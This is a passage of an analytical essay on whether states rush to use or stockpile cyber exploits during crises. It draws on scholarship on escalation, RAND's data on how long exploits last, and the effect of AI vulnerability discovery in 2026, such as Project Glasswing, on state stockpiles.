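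Germany also stood to lose its lead in mobilization within several years, because France and especially Russia planned to expand their railways. Scholars have called that lead a "wasting asset" and argued that it made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914. The fading lead was a motive for preventive war, whereas the race to mobilize was a motive for preemptive attack. An exploit that may expire next year resembles the railway lead. The time to act shrinks to days only when a warned enemy starts to change its systems, just as it shrank in 1914 once the armies began to mobilize.

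The comparison with 1914 fails in one important way, because governments could see the railways and troop trains they were reacting to, while digital preparations are mostly hidden. A government therefore has no visible mobilization to match, which removes part of what drove events then, but it also can't look and confirm that a rival isn't preparing to attack. Healey and Jervis expect defenders to stay on an exhausting permanent alert because they have no warning sign equivalent to tanks massing at the border.

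Historians have also become less sure that mobilization timetables caused an accidental war in 1914, as Gavin notes. European governments already had extensive railways and war plans during the Bosnian crisis of 1908–9, the Moroccan crisis of 1911 and the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, and none of these became a general war. Gavin attributes the 1914 war mainly to political rivalries, and he does not expect digital threats to cause a great-power war by themselves. But he thinks they could make a crisis more dangerous, because governments can't measure each other's capabilities, have less time to decide and may lose sight of what is happening if an attack disables their communications. He thinks these conditions may give states more reason to use digital weapons preemptively.

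### Why the United States, China and Russia might hurry

The defense analysts David Gompert and Martin Libicki argue that the United States and China meet the classic test for crisis instability even without digital weapons. Each side aims its forces at the other's and could do serious damage within hours or days. Whichever side struck first would gain an important advantage, so a crisis over Taiwan, Korea or the seas around China could lead to a war that neither country would rationally want. Gompert and Libicki ask whether the prospect of digital warfare makes one or both sides more inclined to strike first, and say that analysts have paid too little attention to digital warfare's role in preparing the way for other attacks.

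A temporary digital effect gets much of its military value from supporting other forces. Shutting down a radar network for six hours achieves little by itself, but it could decide a battle if aircraft arrive during those hours. The attacker therefore has to time the digital attack to fit the rest of the war plan, and if the other forces are to move early, the digital attack has to come early too.

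James Miller, once the third-ranking official at the Pentagon, makes a similar argument about Russia. In *A New Era in U.S.-Russian Strategic Stability* (2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he and Richard Fontaine write that the American and Russian armed forces both depend heavily on computers and satellites. They argue that an early attack on these systems could bring military and political advantages, possibly without killing anyone, but that opportunities for such attacks "may be fleeting." In a passage that Healey and Jervis quote, Miller explains that each side may worry that the other will reduce its own vulnerabilities, and so may strike while it still can.

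Suppose one state has secret access to another's military logistics network. As relations worsen, the second state's administrators take ordinary precautions, such as installing overdue patches, resetting passwords, looking for intruders and disconnecting machines they don't need. If the first state sees this, it may conclude that it will lose its access within days, which could lead it to attack earlier. The danger is greatest if the precautions are slow and visible, because the first state then has both a warning and time to act on it. Fast precautions would end its access before it could act.

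Miller, Fontaine and Velez-Green (2018), in *Averting the US-Russia Warpath*, describe a further danger after the first blow. A state that has lost some of its satellites or networks may fear losing the rest, and may use its long-range missiles while it can still command them. In the extreme case, that fear could extend to nuclear weapons. Scholars have similarly warned that leaders in China and the United States could feel pressure to use force before an enemy degrades their military networks. In both cases, the weapons that states may rush to use are missiles and aircraft, and digital attacks are the threat to them. An exploit that worked for twenty years could create this pressure as well as one that expired in a month.

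### What leaders would have to believe

A decaying advantage can cause an early attack only if leaders think war is near. If they put the chance of war at 5 percent, a serious digital attack might start a war they would probably have avoided, and letting an exploit expire would do much less harm. Healey and Jervis expect states to face use-or-lose choices only once they anticipate a conflict. Japan's leaders thought war was near in late 1941, but few governments in a crisis are that certain.

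Leaders must also believe that striking first matters. Healey and Jervis say it is not very relevant whether a surprise digital attack could have a strategic effect, because governments act as if it could. They cite the money states spend protecting critical infrastructure and nearly thirty years of official talk about a "cyber Pearl Harbor." This is better evidence that governments fear such an attack than that they expect to gain from launching one.

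Military doctrine is more direct evidence. Miller and colleagues report that Russian strategists see seizing the initiative in the information domain as the key to winning future wars, and that some of them favor preemptive strikes. According to War on the Rocks, a website on defense and foreign policy, Chinese strategists wrote in an influential 2001 military text that precision strikes at the outset could "paralyze the enemy in one stroke." A later edition called for suppressing and destroying the enemy's information systems. A first strike need not do lasting damage to be useful. In the war game described in *Red Kraken*, published by CSIS, another Washington think tank, an attack on US ports was valuable to China mainly because it gained time. But officers who write that initiative wins wars are usually explaining how to fight a war their government has already chosen.

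Finally, leaders must expect the advantage to fade before they need it. Ordinary decay is too slow to make them hurry in a crisis. RAND found that exploits last 6.9 years on average. If they fail at a steady rate, an exploit with that average life would have only about a 1 percent chance of failing during a four-week crisis. Pressure to act early most likely comes from an opponent that is tightening its defenses. It is stronger for access to a particular network, which a search for intruders can end in an afternoon, than for an exploit that works against many targets.

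### Why the peaceful record may not settle the question

One objection to this view is that no digital attack has led to a war. Healey and Jervis acknowledge that states have not answered another state's digital attack with armed force. The best-known armed response to hacking is Israel's 2019 airstrike on a building that it said Hamas hackers were using. Hamas is not a state, and the two sides were already exchanging fire.

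They answer that this record comes from unusually calm years. Digital conflict developed after the Cold War, when the major powers were avoiding armed attacks of every kind. In a passage that Healey and Jervis quote, one of the two and the political scientist Jack Snyder had already argued that the restraint may have come from the balance of power in that period rather than anything inherent in hacking. If so, it could disappear when relations among the great powers become bad enough. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* supports part of this reasoning. In ordinary times, political considerations could cancel out any incentive to use force that digital technology creates, but in a crisis the United States and China would be more likely to act on that incentive, if it exists at all.

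The answer is reasonable, but it also weakens the pessimists' case. If quiet decades can't show that digital weapons are safe in a great-power crisis, they can't show that the escalation inversion is real either, so its supporters have to rely on doctrine, historical comparisons and what officials say they fear. Wars since 2020, above all Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, provide more relevant evidence. But a digital attack in the opening hours may only show that a government that had already decided on war used its perishable weapons first. To support the stronger claim, historians would need a case in which leaders went to war, or went sooner, because they expected a digital advantage to disappear.

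## The view that weapons spent on use are held back

Dozens of governments have set up military hacking units, but few of those units have disrupted or destroyed anything abroad. In *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Smeets says this mismatch was the puzzle behind his book *No Shortcuts*. One explanation is that an owner who expects to lose an exploit by using it will use it only for something important, and in most years nothing important enough comes up.

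Saving an exploit is also a gamble. Suppose a state reserves one for a war that has a 2 percent chance of starting in any given year. If the exploit has an 86 percent chance of lasting each year, roughly what RAND's average implies, the chance that the war comes while it still works is only about 13 percent. Reserving it makes sense only if it would be worth about eight times as much in the war as it is now. A tool that could blind an air-defense network might well be worth that much more. In the meantime, the state can often use the same access to steal documents.

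### Reading a network or wrecking it

An attack usually ends the spying, because the victim looks for the cause and closes the way in. The attacker then loses a source of intelligence as well as an exploit, and the intelligence may have been worth more.

In the fall of 2018, US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force, disrupted the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran propaganda campaigns on American social media. It apparently left alone a more important target, Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. Borghard (2019), in *What a U.S. Operation Against Russian Trolls Predicts About Escalation in Cyberspace*, suggests several possible reasons. The GRU's networks may have been too hard to enter. American hackers may already have been inside them and unwilling to lose that access. Washington may also have feared retaliation. Only the second reason involves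 saving a capability that would be lost through use, and an outsider can't tell from the choice of target which reason mattered.

For some years, US rules took this trade-off into account. A 2019 Cato Institute paper by Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen describes a secret directive of October 2012 in which President Obama required officials to consider how far a digital attack might compromise espionage and whether a conventional operation would suit the target better. In August 2018, President Trump gave the military more freedom to launch digital attacks, apparently with little consultation of other agencies.

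The timing of an attack may therefore depend on who makes the decision. In *Cyberspace in Peace and War*, Libicki expects hackers who work closely with intelligence agencies to attack late, if at all, because they value the information they can read on a target's network. He expects hackers grouped with electronic warfare units, which jam radars and radios, to favor striking alongside the jammers at the outset of a war. This is a plausible tendency, but Libicki infers it from how organizations think and doesn't count cases. Timing may also depend on the target. An air-defense network contains little worth reading, so even an intelligence agency has less reason to spare it than to spare a headquarters' command system.

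Soldiers have their own reasons to save some exploits after a war has begun. Early attacks benefit from surprise, but Libicki points out that later attacks can hit targets that did not exist or were not vulnerable at the start, and that attackers will have more experience by then. A government counting on a quick victory will tend to use its best exploits immediately, while one that expects a long war will want a reserve. In a war over Taiwan, for example, China might use exploits early that it would otherwise save, because delaying the arrival of American forces could decide the outcome.

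### Borghard and Lonergan's case against escalation

Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan extend the argument from single operations to exchanges of attacks. In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), they argue that digital conflict has not escalated because hacking is a poor tool for escalation. They give four reasons.

The first is that a suitable weapon may not exist when a government wants one. Borghard writes that a state may only be able to "hit what it can get." ALSSA, a US military center that publishes on tactics, notes that a digital attack may last several hours but follows weeks, months or years of preparation. A government attacked on Monday can't order a matching attack on Tuesday unless its hackers got into the right network long before.

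Even when the weapon exists, its effects are uncertain and often limited. Victims find workarounds or fix their software, so attackers have trouble sustaining pressure. Of the 272 operations between rival states that Valeriano and Jensen counted for 2000 to 2016, only 11 appear to have won even a temporary political concession. In each case, the attacker also used other means, such as sanctions or military threats.

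The third reason is the trade-off already described, in which a state that attacks can lose its access and its exploits. The last reason is about how the victim responds. Borghard and Lonergan think governments will rarely answer a digital attack with bombs, though they could in principle, because digital attacks seldom cause enough harm to justify it.

These reasons explain why hacking doesn't produce a spiral of retaliation better than they explain why a state wouldn't strike first. A state responding to an attack may lack access, but a state planning its own can choose the date and spend two years preparing. The limited effects also matter less if aircraft or landing ships are due to arrive while the enemy's systems are down. A record of few political concessions is weak evidence about military value, because most of those operations were not supporting an invasion.

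### Spying as the main business

Rovner, who spent a year as a scholar in residence at the NSA and Cyber Command, has a broader explanation for the shortage of attacks. He thinks most states hack for the same reasons they employ spies. His *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* (2019) describes a contest with five elements. Rivals race to collect information and to exploit it. They secretly undermine each other's morale, institutions and alliances, and sabotage each other's capabilities. They also put assets in place to collect intelligence in case of a conflict.

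Such a contest has no clear end point, and success mostly means knowing more than the rival while hiding information from it. That leaves little reason to rush toward a decisive blow. Rovner thinks deterrence is mostly irrelevant here, since no threat will stop a foreign service from collecting information. He makes an exception for major attacks on critical infrastructure. Such attacks take a lot of time, money and organization, and the victim's response would be ferocious, so a threat to retaliate is believable.

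In *Policy Roundtable*, by Chesney, Smeets and colleagues, several specialists split almost evenly on whether digital conflict is an intelligence contest. Michael Warner, a historian at the NSA and Cyber Command, objected that secrecy keeps traditional intelligence work small, whereas online operations can reach millions of people. He also argued that intelligence always serves war, diplomacy or internal security. This second objection matters more for timing because, if Warner is right, access that a state acquired for spying is available for war as soon as the government decides to fight. Rovner already hints at this in his fifth element.

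Smeets suggests, more narrowly, that the short life of digital weapons may explain why states have attacked so much less than they have spied. In Valeriano and Jensen's count of 272 operations over seventeen years, 14.76 percent, or about 40, were attacks meant to degrade or destroy something. The rest were espionage and limited disruption, such as flooding a website with traffic. The true share of destructive attacks is probably lower, because successful spying goes unnoticed.

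This pattern fits quite well with states saving their secret exploits, because flooding a website doesn't use one up. But flooding a website is also mild, so states that only feared retaliation would behave the same way. Destructive attacks that need only a stolen password or a publicly known flaw would be a better test, because saving exploits gives states no reason to avoid them. The dataset contains at most about 40 such attacks, its total for destructive attacks of every kind, so something else must also be holding states back. Part of the reason could be that states want to preserve their access, because even a stolen password can open a network they would rather keep spying on.

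Smeets himself offers another explanation for the missing attacks in the Hear This Idea interview. Cyber commands in countries such as Germany and the Netherlands need a parliamentary mandate to carry out attacks, and can't operate in peacetime. That makes it hard to recruit, train and keep good people. An attack on machinery also takes engineers who understand the machinery. The makers of Stuxnet built a replica of part of the Iranian plant to test their code, which few states could do. Many of the missing attacks may therefore be ones that nobody was able to carry out, and for which there was no weapon in reserve.

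### Secret weapons that deter nobody

A weapon held back in secret can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) takes its title from *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device to deter any nuclear attack but fails to announce it in time. A new tank still works after the enemy has heard of it, but a secret method of disabling North Korean missiles may not, since North Korea could fix the flaw it exploits. If Washington only hinted at the method, North Korea might not believe it. A demonstration would be more convincing, but Washington could then lose the method.

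Green and Long propose that governments deciding whether to reveal a capability ask how unique it is and how well the rival could counter it. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a program in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military command systems. The program would have given the United States a large advantage in a war, but the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so there was an obvious reason to keep it secret. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The ability to intercept this traffic was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air-defense forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

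Most scholars had concluded that states have little reason to reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that this conclusion is too strong for a long peacetime rivalry, where impressing the rival can be worth some loss of effectiveness in war. Their main case is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking these submarines but kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make them quieter. Secrecy protected the advantage only until a spy ring gave it away. The Soviets then made their submarines quieter, as the United States had feared, and it took the United States years to recover some of the capability.

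An exploit for one rival's command network resembles CANOPY WING because it is hard to replace and the rival can patch the flaw it uses. Green and Long's reasoning implies that a state should hide it. This supports the view that such weapons stay in reserve, but holding them back may not make anyone safer. A rival unaware of the weapon may underestimate its owner and take risks it would otherwise avoid.

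Deception sometimes lets a state reveal a weapon without making it useless. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets know that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about how. As late as 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, likewise recommends showing what a weapon can do and hiding the technical details. This is probably harder with an exploit, because a demonstration leaves traces on the victim's machines. A state can instead let a rival discover an intrusion into its power grid. But this proves that the state has access, not that it is willing to cut the power, as an article on War on the Rocks observes about reported American intrusions in Russia.

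Holmes adds that a weapon kept extremely secret may perform badly because nobody has practiced with it under realistic conditions. An exploit saved for years may therefore be less useful than its owner expects.

### When the price of use falls to nothing

The wish to save a weapon is a reason to wait only while its owner expects to keep it. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the loss from using it is w(P − S)V, which is zero once the weapon is as likely to fail unused as used. A government that expects the enemy to disconnect a network tomorrow loses no future access by attacking through it tonight. This is the main reply to the case for restraint, and it fits Healey and Jervis's escalation inversion. States that saved their exploits through twenty quiet years might use them all in the week before a war.

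The peacetime record can't rule that out. In *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?*, Fischerkeller (2022) uses "crisis" to mean a situation with high stakes, time pressure and a raised probability of war. He found no crises in the dataset of digital disputes between rivals that Valeriano and Jensen helped build, while about 23 percent of the cases in a standard dataset of military disputes include one. He concludes that findings from everyday competition are an unsound guide to what happens when war is close.

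But Fischerkeller doesn't show that states would attack early in a crisis. He worries that an attack at such a time could get out of control. It might spread from a military network to a civilian one, or bring down a regional power grid when the attacker had aimed at a small local one. A rival that would accept this as an accident in normal times would probably be more suspicious in a crisis. In the war games he cites, officials mostly held back digital attacks for fear of escalation. That fear doesn't depend on how long an exploit will last, since using one can be just as likely to start a war when the attacker has no military reason to save it.

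Borghard answers that a target that sees a crisis coming will look harder for intruders, so the attacker may have lost access by the time it wants to attack. Attacking earlier would avoid this problem but risk a war that might otherwise never have happened. Even if the attacker gives up little by using a weapon it was about to lose, it also gains little if the effects wear off in a few days and no other forces are ready to exploit them.

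Borghard, who now publishes as Erica Lonergan, goes further in Gambrill and Schroeder (2022), *Assumptions and hypotheticals*. She sees emerging evidence that digital operations can help calm crises, because they lack physical violence and their ambiguity leaves governments room to back down. Fischerkeller is skeptical, particularly of attacks whose effects the attacker can reverse. He draws on Schelling's idea that a government in a crisis should leave its opponent the last clear chance to avoid disaster. A reversible attack may signal that the attacker wants a way out for itself, which could encourage the opponent to push harder. Both positions rest mostly on theory and simulation, since no two nuclear-armed equals have tried to calm a real crisis this way.

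Borghard's point about access applies least to a government that has secretly decided on war. Such a government knows the date, which its target may not, so it can have its access ready. It also has much less reason to worry about provoking a war it already plans to start. Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, cite Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as evidence that some of the usual restraints hold only in certain situations. Lonergan, in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy*, accepts that digital attacks could temporarily paralyze large networks or whole sectors of an economy, but she sees them less as hard power than as another way to pursue strategic goals. Both views can be right if an invader uses its perishable weapons on the first day and they make little difference to the war.

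## The view that exploits last for years, and what AI is changing

The best evidence from before 2026 is that an unused exploit often keeps working for years. If so, a government has little reason to attack this year merely because its exploit might expire by next year. But Healey and Jervis treat the short shelf life of digital weapons as a fact. Many who expect restraint also accept it, although they worry more about losing a weapon by using it. AI may now be shortening the lives of exploits, which would make the premise more accurate than it was when scholars first relied on it.

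### RAND's look inside a private stockpile

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 exploits built between 2002 and 2016 by a private research group, which they give the pseudonym BUSBY. Some of its members worked in the market that supplies governments. Ablon and Bogart checked whether anyone had since made the flaw behind each exploit public, either in a security notice or in a mailing-list post by someone who may not have realized the bug was dangerous. More than half of the flaws were still secret when the data ended in March 2016.

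The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, and Ablon and Bogart put the plausible range for that average at 5.4 to 8.8 years. Individual lifespans varied far more, with a quarter of exploits failing within 1.51 years and another quarter lasting more than 9.5 years. At a constant failure rate, the first quarter would have taken about two years to fail, so the risk seems somewhat higher early on. Ablon and Bogart also noticed that when outsiders found a flaw, they often did so within a year. An exploit that has already survived two years may therefore be less likely to fail soon than a new one.

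An owner that knew which exploits would be short-lived could use those and keep the rest. Ablon and Bogart compared types of flaw, platforms, and open and closed source code, but found no trait that reliably predicted how long an exploit would last. They had few expired exploits to study, so they could have missed a real difference.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* found that exploits BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. If exploits fail at a steady rate, one of these has about an even chance of surviving each year, compared with 86 percent for an exploit with the overall average life. If bought exploits are also shorter-lived outside BUSBY, states that buy their exploits have more reason to use them early than states that build their own.

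Some flaws hardly become less useful to attackers over time. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if it is in a product its maker no longer updates. Other flaws survive only in older versions of a program. Such flaws are useless against a new phone but could be very useful against a power plant or radar station that runs twenty-year-old software.

Ablon and Bogart also measured rediscovery. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the stockpile. Over 90 days the figure was under 1 percent, and over all fourteen years it was 40 percent. The annual figure looks too low, since an average life of 6.9 years implies losses of 13 or 14 percent a year. This is probably partly because 5.7 percent is a median and the years differed widely, so a few bad years would raise the average loss without moving the median much. The two annual rates imply a persistence between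 0.86 and 0.94, which is high enough to favor patience in Axelrod and Iliev's model.

### Why other studies find more rediscovery

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found that 12.7 percent had more than one independent discoverer. The rate was 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser between 2009 and 2017, and 21.9 percent for Android phones in 2016 and 2017. Earlier estimates ranged from 1 to 9 percent.

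These numbers contradict RAND's less than they seem to, because 12.7 percent is the share of flaws in the dataset that several people found, not an annual rate. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. A burst like that would make sense if new code or a new testing tool led many people to look in the same place at once. An owner can learn little from it about the risk to an exploit in its fifth year.

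The studies also covered different groups of people who look for flaws. Companies pay rewards for reports of flaws in popular products, so many bug hunters work on the same code. BUSBY's researchers wanted flaws that would stay secret. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different kinds of flaws than bug hunters do and use different methods, such as reading code by hand instead of relying on automated testing.

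Neither dataset shows whether a rival's intelligence service has found the same flaw, which is what a government most wants to know. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, points out that RAND counted only flaws that became public. If Russia and the United States both secretly held an exploit for the same flaw, RAND would have counted it as alive. The exploit would still work, but neither country would have it to itself, and either could quietly protect its own systems. The data could also overstate how often rivals find the same flaw, since their intelligence services have different targets and may search different software.

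Rediscovery rates also leave out the risk of theft. Even if rediscovery is rare, a leak can end the useful life of many exploits at once. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing stolen NSA hacking tools in 2016, and WikiLeaks published documents on the CIA's tools in March 2017.

### What Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing have found

Most of these flaws were discovered when finding one took a skilled person a lot of time. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS, an AI model first discovered an unknown vulnerability in 2024, and for most of 2025 the number of AI discoveries stayed in the single or double digits. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the US company Anthropic, found more than 500 flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

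On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from the public but gave it to about 50 organizations through a new program, Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. In June it began extending access to about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

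Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had helped it find in version 148.

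Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself, and repairs there have been much slower. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws found by Mythos Preview and its other models. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12 percent. In early June, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the totals at 1,596 reported and 97 fixed, or 6 percent.

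Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the dangerous flaws had patches and that the company had released too little detail to explain why. Anthropic has since published details of many flaws, but those details suggest that the AI may overstate severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both the AI and the maintainers had assessed. The AI rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. A state would have little reason to stockpile a minor flaw, so the raw totals exaggerate how much of this work threatens stockpiles.

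Mythos Preview is no longer the only model of its class. Anthropic's November total includes finds from others, and the company had warned in May that many AI developers would soon have equally capable models. IAPS estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven months, which would mean a Chinese equivalent by around November 2026.

### Do AI's finds overlap with what states hold?

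The risk to any one exploit depends on the share of a program's flaws that AI finds, which can't be worked out from the number found alone. If a program contains 1,000 equally findable flaws and its maker removes 300, each secret exploit for a single flaw has a 30 percent chance of failing. An exploit that needs three separate flaws has only a 34 percent chance of surviving intact, although its owner may be able to replace the broken part. Several of the attack chains that investigators uncovered in 2025 used three or more flaws. But nobody knows how many flaws remain in a large program, so it is unclear whether Mozilla's 271 were most of Firefox's flaws or only a few.

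The flaws that Anthropic has described are fairly similar in kind to those that attackers use. Most are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data outside the space it should use. Others let an attacker skip a login, forge a security certificate or slip commands into a database. Memory errors also accounted for roughly 35 percent of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025, according to *Look What You Made Us Patch*, an annual count from Google (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026).

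The match is less clear for products. Just over half of the 2025 zero-days that Google traced to state espionage groups were in security appliances and devices at the edge of a network, such as routers. Anthropic's own scans cover open-source code, while most of these devices run their makers' private code. But some of the makers are Glasswing partners, and one, Palo Alto Networks, issued a release with more than five times its usual number of patches.

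The gap is probably widest for the weapons that would matter most in a war. IAPS noted that Glasswing's early members were mainly information-technology companies and seemed not to include Siemens, Rockwell or Schneider Electric, which make equipment that controls power grids and factories. Older equipment like this may never receive a patch, even after someone finds a flaw. Military radars also run specialized software that their owners are unlikely to give to a foreign AI company, though a wealthy owner could search the software for flaws with its own model.

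There is little direct evidence of overlap. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, combined two lists of flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. His *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* reports that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Only one of the 14, in the publishing program Ghost, came from Glasswing. Even that one may not be an overlap, because attackers could have learned of the flaw from its patch.

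A low rate of known exploitation doesn't rule out overlap with stockpiles either, because an unused exploit leaves no victims and its owner has no reason to announce that a patch has ruined it. Overlap among defenders is easier to detect. Garrity identified 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them, so independent searchers at least sometimes find the same flaws.

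### The argument for emptying a stockpile now

Written soon after the Mythos announcement, *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* argues that owners of 0-days who expect defenders to soon find the flaws have little time left to benefit from them. It suggests this could make 2026 an unusually dangerous year even if no attacker ever used AI.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, and Axelrod and Iliev's die game shows how large the effect might be. If AI cut persistence from 0.8 to 0.5, an average life of about seventeen months, the lowest roll on which the owner should act would fall from 3 to 2. Just below 0.5, the owner should act on every roll. AI would therefore have to shorten exploits' lives drastically to make a patient owner use every exploit at the first chance.

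The effect would be even smaller within a single crisis. On RAND's figures, the chance of losing an exploit in any four-week period is about 1 percent. It would rise to about 5 percent with P at 0.5 and about 12 percent with P at 0.2. A government that wants to give diplomacy another month would usually accept that risk.

But AI may deplete stockpiles in bursts rather than at a steady rate. Mozilla put 271 fixes into one version of Firefox, so an exploit for the browser could have been fairly safe the week before that release and worthless the week after. An owner who knows that a company has just gained access to a powerful model can guess that a large batch of patches is coming. That deadline creates far more pressure to use an exploit early than a small yearly risk of losing it, although it applies only to exploits for that company's products.

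The argument is weaker for much other software, because it is patched slowly. Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by November, and many users take months to install a fix. An owner can therefore often wait to see which exploits survive. Waiting is also risky, because a patch shows everyone where the flaw was. Within days, criminals may have an exploit that had been secret, and careful targets will start looking for signs that someone has used it.

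A more basic objection is that an expiring exploit doesn't give its owner a motive to attack. If China had a tool that could briefly disable Taiwan's air defenses, the prospect of losing it would be a reason to move up an invasion that China had already decided on, but a very poor reason to start one otherwise.

Espionage is different because there is nearly always something worth reading. The Cipher Brief, a national security website, published an article predicting that patches would cut intelligence services off from sources they had relied on for years, and that the services would scramble for new access, probably with AI of their own. A service facing that loss might use its old exploits to enter as many networks as it could, then install other means of staying inside. That would be a rush to use the stockpile, though hardly anyone would notice it at the time.

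### Cheap replacement makes attacks more common but less urgent

If AI can also supply new exploits, an owner has less need to hurry but also less reason to save what it has.

A small addition to Axelrod and Iliev's model shows how these effects fit together. Keep the other symbols as before, and let V₀ be the value of having no exploit but hoping to find another. The owner should then use a working exploit when the stakes exceed:

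w(P − S)(V − V₀)

Without replacement, V₀ is zero and this is the original rule. Suppose instead that the owner can count on getting a new exploit after a year without one. Then V₀ = wV, or 0.9V, so an owner who loses an exploit loses only a tenth of its value. With P = 0.8 and S = 0.4, the owner should now act on any roll of the die instead of waiting for a 3.

Cheap replacement therefore makes states more willing to use exploits in everyday operations. It doesn't give them a reason to rush to use one before it stops working, because a state that misses its chance this year will have another weapon next year. On this reasoning, a state with strong AI should hack more often but feel less pressure to act quickly in a crisis.

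Lohn reaches a similar conclusion about crises for a different reason. If AI lets attackers get into a network and cause damage on short notice, they will feel less "use it or lose it" pressure. They will also have less reason to break into a rival's systems ahead of time in case of war, an intrusion that could worsen a crisis if it were discovered during one. Similarly, according to IAPS, a state with enough computing power could search a particular target's software for flaws when it needed them, instead of keeping a stockpile that slowly goes out of date.

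Even before AI, building a working exploit for a known flaw was fairly quick. BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days once they had found a usable flaw. The harder parts were finding the flaw and getting into the right network. Lohn expects AI to speed up much of this, but says some steps may stay slow. For example, attackers need online accounts and identities that look genuine, and companies that provide internet services could delay them by checking customers' identities.

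Lohn also acknowledges that an attack that needs only days of preparation gives the target less time to detect it. In Schelling's analysis, poor warning was one of the things that could make two frightened opponents shoot. AI could therefore reduce an attacker's fear of losing its weapon while increasing the defender's fear of a surprise attack. Governments would still see political signs of trouble, such as troop movements and public threats, which AI does little to speed up.

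The relief also won't reach every state. A state with old exploits but no strong AI would lose its stockpile as foreign companies patched the flaws, and it could not quickly rebuild. Such a state would have the strongest reason to use its exploits early, especially if it bought many of them from brokers. Even a state with excellent AI can replace its exploits cheaply only while there are plenty of flaws left to find. If defenders eventually remove most flaws, the remaining exploits would become rare and valuable again, and their owners would have good reason to save them.

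### What a rush would look like in the counts

If owners had started using up their stockpiles after April 2026, investigators should eventually see an unusual number of zero-days in use. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The annual total had stayed between 60 and 100 for several years, so an extra twenty would hardly stand out.

Totals for individual states are more sensitive to a rush to use exploits. Google attributed at least 10 zero-days to Chinese espionage groups in 2025, up from five in 2024, and none to North Korea, down from five. If Chinese services used another 20 in a few months and investigators detected half of them, China's annual total would double. That increase would be visible, but these totals also vary a good deal without a rush.

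In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed the use of more zero-days to spyware companies and their customers than to state espionage groups. Spyware companies make money by letting clients use their exploits all the time, so they aren't saving them for a war. We could therefore learn little from their behavior after Mythos about how a military would treat its reserve of exploits.

Figures for the first half of 2026 show no obvious rush. Garrity counted 495 flaws that researchers newly confirmed as exploited, about 10 percent more than in the previous six months. Attackers had used about 116 of them (23.43 percent) on or before the day the flaw became public. The share for 2025 as a whole was 28.93 percent. If that share held in the second half of 2025, the number for those six months was about 130. VulnCheck's count is much broader than Google's and includes many website add-ons, so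 its numbers aren't comparable with Google's 78 and 90.

More than half of the period came before the Mythos announcement, which leaves only about twelve weeks when a rush could have appeared. Mosk's comparison, which also found no detectable rise in zero-days, has the same weakness. Detection is incomplete too. Google's researchers think their counts miss many attacks on network devices, which often lack software to record an intrusion. They also think attackers who target browsers have become better at hiding.

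Later figures don't settle the matter. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, showed 674 newly listed exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026. It dates each flaw by when a catalogue listed it, not when attacks began, so it is a poor guide to a sudden rush. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in late September, found that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. But attackers can speed up without using stockpiled exploits. In Garrity's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, which suggests that attackers were getting faster at using published flaws.

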